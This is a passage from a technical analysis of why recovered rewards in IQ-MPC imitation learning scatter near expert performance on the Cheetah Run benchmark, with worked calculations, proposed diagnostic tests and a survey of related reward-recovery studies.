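The same resampling would work for recovered rewards. One could train five IQ-MPC models on resamples of the 100 Cheetah demonstrations, decode rewards for the same steps from each model, and put them on a common scale. If independent sampling errors cause the scatter, averaging the five rewards at each step should reduce the residual variance to about a fifth. Scatter that all five models share would remain, and more demonstrations of the same kind would probably not remove it.

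## Explanations from the critic, the task and the plot

The scatter could also come from errors in the value networks, a true reward that ignores most of the robot's posture, the number of points in the plot, or training that had not settled. Li and colleagues tested none of these on Cheetah. The calculations below are therefore inferences that use some invented numbers, and the measurements come from related systems.

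### How much scatter there is to explain

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2, which supplied the demonstrations, scores 915 on Cheetah Run after a million time steps. A run in the benchmark of Tassa and colleagues lasts 1,000 simulator steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, so TD-MPC2 averages about 0.92 per step. A robot that speeds up evenly over the first tenth of the run and then holds a reward of 0.96 would score 912, which is close enough to use as a model of the plotted runs.

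In this model, 90% of the steps have almost the same true reward. If the true reward varies among those steps with a standard deviation of 0.02, its standard deviation over the whole run is 0.17, nearly all of it from the difference between speeding up and steady running. With a correlation of 0.87, a linear fit to the true reward leaves 24% of the variance in the recovered reward unexplained. If the recovered reward rises one for one with the true reward, the scatter around the fitted line has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

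If the scatter were the same everywhere, the correlation among the fast steps alone would be only about 0.2. A correlation of 0.87 could therefore show little more than the model's ability to distinguish a robot that is speeding up from one that is running.

### A small difference between large values

Li and colleagues read the reward out of the critic, the usual name for the networks that estimate Q. An error of 0.5 is only 1% of a Q-value of 50, but it is five times the scatter of 0.10. How much of it reaches the reward depends on whether the errors in Q(s,a) and V(s′) cancel. If both have a standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the error in Q(s,a) − γV(s′) has a standard deviation of

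σ√(1 + γ² − 2γρ)

With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the reward error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.005 |

The correlation is probably high because the same networks evaluate two similar states. A critic that overestimates all values by the same amount would add almost no scatter to the rewards.

Errors proportional to value would be only moderately larger near the expert's level, because a value includes future rewards and a trained Cheetah at a standstill is about to run fast. In the model above, with 500 controller steps per run and γ = 0.99, the value is about 75 at the start and 96 in steady running. The standard deviation of the errors would therefore be only 28% larger for the fast steps, although the true reward rises from 0 to 0.96.

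Speed could also matter more because the robot's state changes more from one step to the next when it moves faster, so the two errors cancel less. Suppose the error in the value rises and falls by 0.25 over each stride. The reward error then has a standard deviation of 0.055 if a stride takes 20 steps and 0.11 if it takes 10. The second figure is enough to account for all the scatter among the fast steps, even though 0.25 is only about a quarter of a percent of 96.

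This mechanism would produce the near-expert spread even if entropy played no part. Its distinctive prediction is that the scatter depends on how much the state changes per step, not on the true reward. The two are correlated in running tasks, but in a task that rewards standing still, such as the benchmark's Hopper Stand, the steps with the highest rewards should scatter least.

All of this assumes that the Q-values are large, which the correlation does not show. Subtracting 0.9 from every recovered reward would leave the correlation at 0.87 but lower every Q-value by 90. The chi-square penalty pulls rewards towards zero as the learner approaches expert performance, so the Q-values in IQ-MPC may be well below 96. A 1% error in them would then matter less, but an error of a fixed size would matter just as much.

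Critic error also overlaps with ambiguity. An error that raises every Q-value in a state and the soft value by the same amount changes the rewards exactly as potential shaping does. Only the penalty on large rewards counteracts such errors, so ambiguity could let them persist even though the entropy term does not determine which ones occur.

### What researchers have measured about critic error

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were off by 15% on Hopper Stand, where the robot has four controls, by 231% on Dog Trot, and by 2,159% on a task where a humanoid with 61 controls had to run.

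They attribute the overestimation to a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner chooses the actions that produce the training data, but the critic estimates the value of following the policy network. In their toy example, a planner that looks one step ahead always makes the right choice when it starts on the left of a small map. From there it never visits the other end state, whose value the critic overestimates, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. When it starts on the right, the overestimate leads it to the worse end state.

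IQ-MPC has the same arrangement, in which the planner acts in the environment while V(s′) depends on an action from the policy network. Cheetah has six controls, which makes it closer to Hopper than to the humanoid. An error of 15% in a value of 50 is 7.5, and nearly all of it would have to cancel for the recovered rewards to reach a correlation of 0.87. But TD-MPC2 trains its critic on known rewards, so its estimates can be checked against real returns. In IQ-MPC the critic defines the reward, so an error can only be a departure from the Q-function that the objective would ideally select. The percentages therefore show how inaccurate this type of network can be, but they aren't estimates of the error in IQ-MPC.

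Where the errors are large matters most for the near-expert spread. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) studied this on Dog Run with BMPC, a relative of TD-MPC2. They measured rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, across episodes. The middle column uses the disagreement among the five value networks.

| How the agent chose actions | Return and value error | Return and disagreement | Disagreement and value error |
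|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | −0.74 | −0.93 | 0.68 |
| Sampling planner, as in TD-MPC2 | −0.66 | −0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gradient-based planner | −0.59 | −0.80 | 0.46 |

Errors and disagreement were both larger in episodes with low returns, which is the opposite of what the critic explanation requires. But this result compares whole episodes in which the dog ran well with episodes in which it ran badly, whereas the Cheetah plot compares steps within good runs.

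Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They used a TD-MPC2 critic trained without the planner to evaluate runs by the stronger BMPC agent. It gave every episode nearly the same value, and these values were considerably too low, so the error must have been largest for the best runs. A critic trained with the planner had much smaller errors and was most accurate for the runs with lower returns.

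These results are consistent with each other if a critic is accurate on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. IQ-MPC trains on expert demonstrations from the start and later also on its own fast runs, so its critic should be at least as accurate for fast running as for speeding up. If critic error causes the wider spread of rewards near expert performance, the more likely reason is that errors cancel less at high speed, but no one has measured this for IQ-MPC.

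As a rough check, one could decode the reward of each plotted step separately from each of IQ-MPC's five value networks and see whether the results differ more between networks at high true rewards. Similar results would not prove that the decoded rewards are correct, since networks trained on the same data can make the same error.

### Sampled actions and predicted states

The read-out itself can add noise. In the planning algorithm of Li and colleagues, V(s′) comes from a single action â drawn from the policy network:

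V(s′) ≈ Q(s′,â) − β log π(â|s′)

For an exact soft-optimal policy this adds no noise, because the expression has the same value for every action. A real policy network is only approximately optimal, and with β = 0.0001 the second term is too small to compensate for differences in Q. Suppose Q drops by 0.05 when one control is one standard deviation away from its best setting. With six independent controls, the drop would average 0.3, shifting all the rewards up by about that much, and its standard deviation would be 0.17, which is larger than the scatter of 0.10.

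Li and colleagues do not say whether they used one action or averaged over many when they made the plot. Decoding the same steps twice with the same trained model would be an easy check, because any difference between the two results must come from the sampling. Averaging over 100 actions would cut this noise to a tenth. Sampling could cause the near-expert spread only if, in fast running, the policy network were less precise or Q were more sensitive to the action.

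Predicting the next state adds another error. The critic's loss uses the code of the actual next state during training, but the read-out uses the code that the dynamics network predicts. If a prediction is off by 0.02 and the value changes by 5 per unit of distance in the code, the reward is off by 0.1.

On manipulation tasks, Li and colleagues add a gradient penalty, which pushes the slope of Q towards 1. The same prediction error would then change the reward by only about 0.02. They left the penalty out on locomotion tasks, including Cheetah, because it did not significantly improve performance. The objective therefore does not directly limit the slope on Cheetah, the task in the plot.

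Fast running may be harder to predict, since the feet hit the ground harder and the state changes more per step. But fast steps are the most common in the demonstrations, so the dynamics network has more examples of them to learn from. Decoding the rewards again with the actual next state, which the simulator provides, would show how much of the scatter comes from prediction error.

### Many strides, one true reward

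Cheetah's true reward stops rising at 10 m/s, but the recovered reward could keep rising. If the robot often ran faster than that, steps with the same true reward of 1 would then have different recovered rewards. For example, if the recovered reward rose by 0.1 per m/s, speeds spread evenly between 10 and 11 m/s would add a scatter of about 0.03.

But the cap probably matters little. According to *GeMPO* (2026), the robot is physically unable to reach 10 m/s, so the task is effectively to run as fast as possible. Of the eight methods compared in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the best four all score between 909 and 919, which is consistent with the robot's body setting the limit. The torso may briefly exceed 10 m/s within a stride, but an average reward of 0.96 makes long stretches above that speed unlikely.

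A broader version of this explanation works without the cap, because the recovered reward can differ between postures that have the same true reward, as in the two-state gait. A recovered reward that rises and falls by 0.14 over each stride has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is enough to account for the scatter on its own.

If this explanation is right, the difference between recovered and true reward should repeat with every stride. Critic errors could also repeat in this way, but they would probably differ between training seeds. A pattern that reflects the demonstrations or the robot's mechanics should look similar in every seed.

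Posture would explain an increase in scatter near the expert's level only if, at high speed, the robot used more varied postures or the recovered reward responded more strongly to them. Shorter strides would increase the scatter because the value would change more from step to step.

### More points look like more variance

Even with constant variance, a scatter plot looks more spread out where it has more points, because larger samples tend to include more extreme values. The distance between the highest and lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 3.7 standard deviations, and for 500 draws it averages 6.1.

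In the model above, 250 of the plot's 2,500 points come from steps spent speeding up, about 26 for every 0.1 of true reward. The other 2,250 lie near a true reward of 0.96. If the points were independent, the recovered rewards would span about 4.0 standard deviations in a band of slow steps and 6.9 in the band of fast steps. The cloud would therefore look about 1.7 times as tall on the right, although the standard deviation is the same everywhere. Successive steps resemble each other, so the actual spans would be smaller, but the right side would still look taller.

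If the learner performs about as well as the expert, its measured scores will cluster near the expert's, which would explain the uneven numbers of points. Li and colleagues report only that the variance looks higher in their plot, so the uneven numbers could account for the whole observation. Computing the standard deviation in each band would show whether they do, as long as the comparison allows for the small samples. With 26 independent points, an estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 14%, and by more if the points are correlated.

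Wide bands also add to the measured spread, because recovered rewards vary with the true rewards inside each band. In a band of true rewards from 0 to 0.5, with evenly spread points and a slope of 1, this adds a standard deviation of 0.14. It adds less in a band from 0.5 to 1, because most of the points there lie close to 0.96. Wide bands therefore make the slow steps look more variable and could hide a real spread near expert performance. To avoid this, one can subtract the fitted line and then draw the same number of points from each band.

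### A critic that separates too well, or no longer

The critic in IQ-MPC has to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. Training can go wrong if the critic does this so well that the policy gets no useful guidance, or if the learner becomes so similar to the expert that there is hardly anything left to distinguish.

A critic that is too discriminating responds to small differences in style. Suppose the learner runs as fast as the expert but uses half of its postures twice as often as the expert does and the rest half as often. With the penalty on mixed data and α = 0.5, the overused postures get a reward of −0.67 and the underused ones get 0.67, so the standard deviation is 0.67 among steps with the same true reward. If the learner instead visits all slow postures 20% too often, they all get the same reward, −0.18. Rewards would therefore vary more near expert performance if the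 learner's fast running differed from the expert's in more ways than its first few steps do.

When the critic can no longer tell the expert from the learner, the reward signal fades and the reward changes mostly by chance. IQ-MPC trains on batches of 256 short stretches. If half come from the expert's store and half from the learner's, and there are ten equally common kinds of fast stride, each kind appears about 13 times from each store. A difference of five between the two counts is ordinary, and would pull the reward for that kind of stride towards 0.4 or −0.4. The learning rate is small, so one batch moves the reward only slightly, but the direction keeps changing.

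Slow steps may be less affected. Many of the slow steps in the learner's store come from its early attempts, so the critic mostly receives the same target for them. Fast steps come from both expert and learner, and their targets conflict. Li and colleagues do not report the mix of data, so this is an inference.

*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) gives direct evidence that IQ-MPC can be unstable on Cheetah. With longer training, the agent eventually failed on Cheetah Run and Dog Stand. On Reacher Hard and several manipulation tasks, the critic became too discriminating even with the gradient penalty, and the learner did not reach the expert's level. When the agent was trained on Cheetah from images, the same problem appeared with demonstrations from an expert that had used the robot's state, but not with those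 from an expert that had also learned from images.

In the same follow-up, they measured the size of the gradients, which affects how much each batch changes the networks. On Cheetah, the gradient norm averaged 131.7 and peaked at 2,342.6 for IQ-MPC. For their new method, which estimates how common a step is in the expert's and learner's data, it averaged 0.34 and peaked at 3.1. They take the small gradients as a sign of stability.

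The difference in gradient norms between the two methods is limited evidence of instability, because they minimise different losses, and multiplying a loss by 100 multiplies its gradients by 100. Within IQ-MPC, large gradients did not coincide with failure. The average gradient norm was 344.6 on Walker Run, where the agent performed well, and 11.3 on Reacher Hard, where it didn't learn properly. Walker's recovered rewards also followed the true ones more closely than Cheetah's did. The agent's failure in long training is better evidence of instability than the gradient norms.

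Researchers disagree about how to describe the cause. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) count IQ-Learn among the non-adversarial methods because it updates reward and policy together. They still consider such methods sensitive to errors, since nothing ensures that each change to the reward improves the fit to the expert. A gradient step is only sure to improve the fit if it is small enough. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues call IQ-Learn adversarial when actions are continuous, because the policy must then be trained separately and competes with the critic. Under either description, the reward can keep changing after the behaviour looks good.

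Al-Hafez and colleagues describe another problem in cyclic tasks such as running. The recorded runs stop at a fixed time without reaching a final state, so nothing sets the overall scale of Q, and the results of training vary more. They set the Q-value of every expert step to a fixed target, which would be 200 with IQ-MPC's α and γ = 0.99. They also clip the critic's targets to keep its values from exploding. The lack of a set scale would not in itself widen the cloud in the plot. If all the Q-values drift up by 10, every recovered reward rises by 0.1, which moves the cloud without changing its shape.

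Li and colleagues do not say how long they trained the model in the plot. Saving the model at several points late in training and decoding the same steps each time would show whether the rewards had settled. Their newer method computes the reward directly instead of subtracting one value from another. If its rewards showed the same spread on Cheetah, the subtraction could not be the cause.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

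The predictions differ most clearly when every test uses the same steps. One can average the steps' recovered rewards over several training seeds, compare bands with equal numbers of points, retrain without the entropy term, or average the rewards over whole strides. The last test works because shaping largely cancels over a stride that starts and ends in the same state. When γ = 0.99, it changes the average reward over such a stride by only 1% of the average potential.

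Drawing equal numbers of points is the easiest test because it needs only the data already in the plot. If the spread remains, retraining without the entropy term would test the explanation that Li and colleagues propose. Averaging over strides is less decisive because it should remove most of the scatter under several of the explanations. The table shows what should happen to the near-expert spread in each case.

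| Explanation | Average over seeds | Equal numbers of points per band | No entropy term | Average over whole strides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and entropy | Stays, if the objective selects the same reward each time | Stays | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Critic error | Shrinks, except for errors that all seeds share | Stays | Changes little | Mostly disappears if the error is the same for all actions in a state |
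| Sampled actions in the read-out | Shrinks, and also shrinks with more samples from one model | Stays | May shrink slightly if the policy becomes more precise | Shrinks to about a third for strides of 10 steps |
| Prediction error in the next state | Shrinks, except for errors that all seeds share | Stays | Changes little | Shrinks, unless the errors point the same way throughout the stride |
| True reward ignores posture | Stays, if the pattern comes from the demonstrations or the robot's mechanics | Stays | Changes little | Mostly disappears |
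| More points at high reward | Stays, but only as a wider range and not a higher variance | Disappears | No change | Stays while fast strides outnumber slow ones |
| Unstable training | Shrinks, and differs between saved models from one run | Stays | Hard to predict, since entropy also affects training | Shrinks less if the critic misjudges whole strides |

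## Other experiments that compare recovered and true rewards

Several other studies compare recovered rewards with true ones. Most summarise the comparison in a single correlation, and none of those below reports how the scatter changes with the true reward. The few results about high rewards suggest less scatter there, but they come from different settings and could have other causes.

### Comparisons of whole episodes

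Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on 10 demonstrations of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and compared each episode's total recovered reward with its total true reward. The correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert from the learner, and 0.72 for SQIL, which gives expert steps a reward of 1 and all other steps 0. They conclude that the recovered rewards are almost linear in the true ones and do not mention a change in spread.

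Adding up the rewards of an episode can hide most of the scatter in the rewards of single steps. Suppose Hopper's true returns are spread evenly between 0 and the expert's 3,500, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the recovered and true returns have a correlation of 0.99, the recovered returns scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 144. If the errors of successive steps are independent, the rewards of single steps could have a standard deviation of 4.6 around their own line, which is more than the expert's average reward of 3.5 per step. The episode totals therefore can't be compared directly with the step rewards in the Cheetah plot.

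The correlation limits how much the episode totals can spread near the expert's level. If all the scatter were in the best fifth of episodes, its standard deviation there would be about 320, or 9% of the expert's return.

Garg and colleagues list correlations for four more tasks: 0.99 for CartPole, 0.92 for Lunar Lander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong. The CartPole figure must also compare episodes, because the true reward there is 1 at every step and nothing can correlate with a constant. A CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, so its true return is the number of steps. If the recovered reward were 0.3 at every step, whatever the agent did, its total over an episode would correlate perfectly with the true return. Hopper episodes also end early when the robot falls, so episode length may explain part of Hopper's 0.99. Half-Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps,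 so differences in length cannot raise the correlation, and it is lower.

IQ-Learn and the classical maximum-entropy algorithm recovered similar rewards in a grid world, but any pattern that comes from maximum entropy could appear in both. Also, if only one or two squares in a grid world have the highest true reward, there are too few values to estimate the variance of recovered rewards near expert performance.

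Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, extended inverse soft-Q learning to demonstrations of several skill levels. In their main robot experiments, the learner had 1,000 steps from an expert and 10,000 and 25,000 steps from two weaker levels, made by adding noise to the expert's actions. To test reward recovery on five simulated robots, they added increasing amounts of noise to a trained agent's actions and compared the recovered and true returns of the resulting episodes. They report a linear relationship on all five tasks but give no correlations.

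This design covers a wide range of returns, but it is a weak test of the near-expert spread. With little noise, the episodes are nearly identical, so they don't include different ways of running equally well. If the recovered reward favoured one good stride over another, the plot probably wouldn't show it.

The same experiment included two reduced versions of the method. One removes the term that matches the demonstrations, and the other removes a penalty that pulls the recovered reward towards a reference reward, which makes it close to IQ-Learn. According to Hoang and colleagues, both fail to give the right relationship on some tasks. For a fixed policy, the full objective has its maximum at

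r = r̄ + (1 − ρ_π/ρ_U)/(2α)

where r̄ is the reference reward, ρ_U is the weighted mix of the demonstrators' visits, and α is the strength of the penalty. When the learner matches the mix, the recovered reward equals the reference reward, whereas IQ-Learn's chi-square penalty would pull it to zero. In practice they train on a simpler lower bound, so the formula is approximate. It still suggests that much of the linear relationship comes from the reference reward, which already ranks the demonstrators by skill.

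Hoang and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the reference reward for one training seed per task. This reward varied less on expert demonstrations than on weaker ones, the opposite of the pattern in maximum-entropy rewards. However, its training loss penalises differences in reward within each skill level, and rewards are probably easier to make uniform across 1,000 expert steps than across 25,000 noisy ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about rewards from a maximum-entropy objective.

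### Comparisons of single steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of rewards at single steps, in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They computed the rewards of nine methods on the same state-action samples in six tasks and averaged over five runs. The table shows the results for IQ-Learn and their own method, LFIRL. A rank correlation measures how closely two quantities agree on the order of the samples, regardless of the distances between them.

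| Task | IQ-Learn, Pearson | IQ-Learn, rank | LFIRL, Pearson | LFIRL, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Medium maze | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Large maze | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

IQ-Learn's rewards follow the true rewards much less closely here than in Garg and colleagues' comparison of episode totals. The tasks and implementations differ, but one would expect a weaker match when errors at individual steps no longer average out. In the kitchen task, a linear function of the true rewards explains only 12% of the variance in IQ-Learn's rewards.

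The rank correlations are higher than the Pearson correlations in every row, which happens when the relationship is curved or a few rewards are far off. For example, suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and recovered rewards are exact, except that 1% of them are too high or too low by 3. The Pearson correlation falls to 0.69, but the rank correlation falls only to about 0.98. A few such errors among the expert-level steps would look like a near-expert spread in a plot, but the correlations cannot show where the errors are.

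LFIRL differs from IQ-Learn in how it handles the part of the reward that behaviour does not determine. It first trains a diffusion policy on the demonstrations. This network produces actions by gradually removing noise, and it gives the slope of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, that slope equals the slope of Q(s,a) divided by the temperature. Matching the slopes determines Q up to an offset b(s) in each state. This offset is arbitrary in the same way as the function ν in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

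Chen and colleagues choose the offset mainly by keeping squared rewards small across observed transitions and setting the value to zero in states where an episode has ended. They then train a separate network to predict the resulting rewards. Leaving out the offset lowered task performance throughout, which suggests that the rule for choosing it matters. But the better correlations may also come from the separate network, because fitting a smooth function to noisy rewards averages out some of the noise. IQ-Learn and IQ-MPC compute each reward directly by subtraction, without fitting a network to the results.

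Training the same method twice can also give different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fits rewards to the choices of 52 people in a pedestrian task and 47 in a highway task, using two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Rewards from different training runs for the same person had average correlations of 0.80 to 0.88.

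If each run's reward consists of a part shared by all runs and an independent part, such a correlation equals the shared part's proportion of the variance, so between 12% and 20% of the variance would be specific to one run. A straight line left 24% of the variance in IQ-MPC's Cheetah rewards unexplained, and differences this large between runs could account for at least half of that. However, human choices in simple tasks are very different from a running robot's movements, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

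Recovered rewards can also differ from the true reward when there is no sampling error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) starts from the complete optimal policy in a 16 × 16 grid and solves directly for a reward, without maximum entropy. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards, which is 1 if they are proportional, was 0.85. The best policy under the recovered reward chose the same action as the true optimal policy in 94% of the squares. Since the method had the exact policy, the mismatch must come from ambiguity and the rule for choosing among rewards. Ambiguity can therefore make recovered rewards differ from true ones even without maximum entropy.

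### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.85, like Cheetah's 0.87, can occur whether recovered rewards vary equally at all true rewards, more near expert performance, or more at low true rewards. Separate correlations for low and high true rewards distinguish these patterns. In the table, true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and recovered rewards equal them on average.

| Standard deviation, lower half | Standard deviation, upper half | Correlation, all steps | Correlation, lower half | Correlation, upper half |
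|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

This works only because the true rewards cover equal ranges in both halves. In Cheetah, most fast steps have almost the same true reward, so the correlation between recovered and true rewards would be low for those steps even with little scatter. The standard deviation around the fitted line avoids this problem.

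*IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward functions behind trained language models and compares them with the known originals. The average Pearson correlation was 0.885. The paper also includes a rare check of the high-reward end, comparing the 10% of responses that the original and reconstructed functions each score highest. The two groups overlapped by 91% on average.

The 91% overlap is much higher than the 67% or so that a correlation of 0.885 would produce if both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same scatter at every level. The reconstructed rewards may scatter less at the top, or the best responses may score so far above the rest that they would stay in the top group even if their own scores scattered widely. Because of this second possibility, and because language-model responses differ from a runner's steps, the result is only weak evidence against the idea that recovered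 rewards generally vary more near expert performance.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare recovered and true rewards separately for states that an agent's demonstrations visit and states they miss. Their method learns from many agents with different rewards in the same environment, so one agent's demonstrations can fill gaps in another's. They report that it recovers rewards in the missed states better than the methods they compare it with.

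Their account of coverage, like finite-sample theory, suggests that errors are larger away from the expert. Lowering an agent's temperature makes its choices reveal more about its preferences in each state it visits, but it visits fewer states. A similar split by true reward would directly test whether recovered rewards vary more near expert performance.

To deal with shaping, Tran and colleagues assume that the average reward in each state, over a fixed distribution of actions, is known. This wouldn't work for Cheetah, where every action in a given state has the same reward, so knowing the average would mean knowing the reward.

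### Removing shaping before the comparison

To keep shaping from affecting the comparison of two rewards, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a distance they call EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. They first replace each reward function R with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the reward for reaching s′, it lowers the rewards for leaving s′ by a corresponding amount, and the added terms cancel the two changes. They likewise cancel the effect of the potential at s.

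For the two-state gait with stalling, the formula gives these values if A and B are equally likely in the random draws:

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (stride) | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| B to A (stride) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A to A (stall) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to B (stall) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Over the four transitions, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.35, but after the replacement they are identical. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

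Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return one loses by optimising the recovered reward. For finite states and actions, the loss is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those of the two optimal policies, with 1 as the best case. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100. With K = 1 and ‖R‖ close to 1, the bound falls below 100 only when D is under about 0.06, which requires a correlation above 0.99. The correlations in the experiments above are mostly far too low for such a guarantee, even if they had come from rewards with the shaping removed.

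Like Li and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues write that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning "selects the highest entropy reward function consistent with the demonstrations", so this shorthand was in use before the explanation of the Cheetah plot. In the later primer with Toyer, Gleave attributes the entropy to the policy rather than to the reward function.

EPIC's main practical weakness is that it samples the next state S′ independently of the state s and action A, so it needs rewards for impossible transitions. For Cheetah, it would need the reward for going from a standstill to 8 m/s in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that learned rewards are inaccurate on transitions outside their training data. *STARC* (2023) proves more generally that no distance of this type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a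 small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

IQ-MPC's rewards avoid the impossible transitions, because Q(s,a) − γV(s′) is the sum of a part that depends on s and a and a part that depends on s′. If Q̄(s) is the average of Q(s,A) over the random actions, the replacement simplifies to

[Q(s,a) − Q̄(s)] − γ[V(s′) − Q̄(s′)] + constant

Removing shaping turns a true reward that depends only on the current state into γ times the next state's reward, minus a constant. One could therefore redraw the Cheetah plot with shaping removed from both axes and measure the scatter at each level. If the near-expert spread disappeared, shaping would have caused it. A remaining spread would be harder to interpret, because Q̄ depends on random actions that a trained policy seldom takes, and the value networks' estimates for those actions may be poor.

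In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) used EPIC to measure how close maximum causal entropy rewards came to the true reward as the number of demonstrations grew. In a grid with obstacles, where the reward depended on three features shared by many squares, a few trajectories were enough for good results. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb a hill, they divided the task into 10,000 states and gave each its own feature. The recovered reward was poor until they had about 400 trajectories.

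In the grid, features shared across states prevent much of the scatter, as a single speed feature would in Cheetah, while a separate feature for each state allows that scatter. But EPIC reduces each comparison to one number, so Sanghvi and colleagues cannot show whether the errors were larger near the expert's level.

### Criticisms of maximum-entropy rewards

*BC-IRL* (2023) makes a criticism of maximum-entropy rewards that is relevant to their spread. It argues that the objective fits the reward too closely around the demonstrations, so the reward gives poor guidance in states they do not cover. Its alternative method changes the reward so that a policy trained on it imitates the demonstrations better. In difficult generalisation tests on robotic control tasks, this method more than doubled the success rate of earlier methods.

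If this criticism applies to IQ-MPC, recovered rewards should be least reliable away from the expert's behaviour, so they should scatter more at low true rewards. The slow steps in the Cheetah plot may not be a good test of this, because the demonstrations also include slow steps at the start, while the robot gets up to speed. Runs with falls or unusual strides would be a better test.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a different criticism, which concerns tasks where the same action in the same state can earn different rewards by chance. Maximum-entropy methods match the expert's average return, so they cannot distinguish two rewards with equal averages but different variances. Wu and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of returns and penalise a recovered reward to the extent that it makes the learner more likely than the expert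 to exceed a given return.

One experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with two goals. One goal had a reliable reward, and the other had a random reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A cautious agent supplied 10 demonstrations and chose the reliable goal in 9 of them. The new method recovered both goals and the variance of the risky one. A Bayesian method that matches only averages recovered the goals reasonably well, but it also produced some false high rewards elsewhere and did not recover the variance.

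In their version of Half-Cheetah, the robot has a 10% chance of a penalty of 70 when it exceeds a set speed. The penalty gives the true reward a standard deviation of 21 above that speed, even when the robot repeats the same step, and adds no variation below it. A plot of single rewards could therefore show more scatter at high speeds simply because the task is riskier there. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the average return their method estimates and the average true return, which again does not show where the scatter is.

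They also removed parts of their method one at a time and scored each version on a scale from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the full one. Replacing the comparison of whole distributions with a comparison of averages lowered the score to 0.22, even though the recovered reward could still be random. Allowing the reward to vary is therefore not enough if the objective doesn't use information about that variance.

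This criticism concerns random variation in the reward for a single step. The standard Cheetah task has no such variation, so the criticism does not explain the scatter that Li and colleagues saw. It does weaken the idea that the variance of a maximum-entropy reward is informative, because matching average returns does not require that variance to be meaningful.
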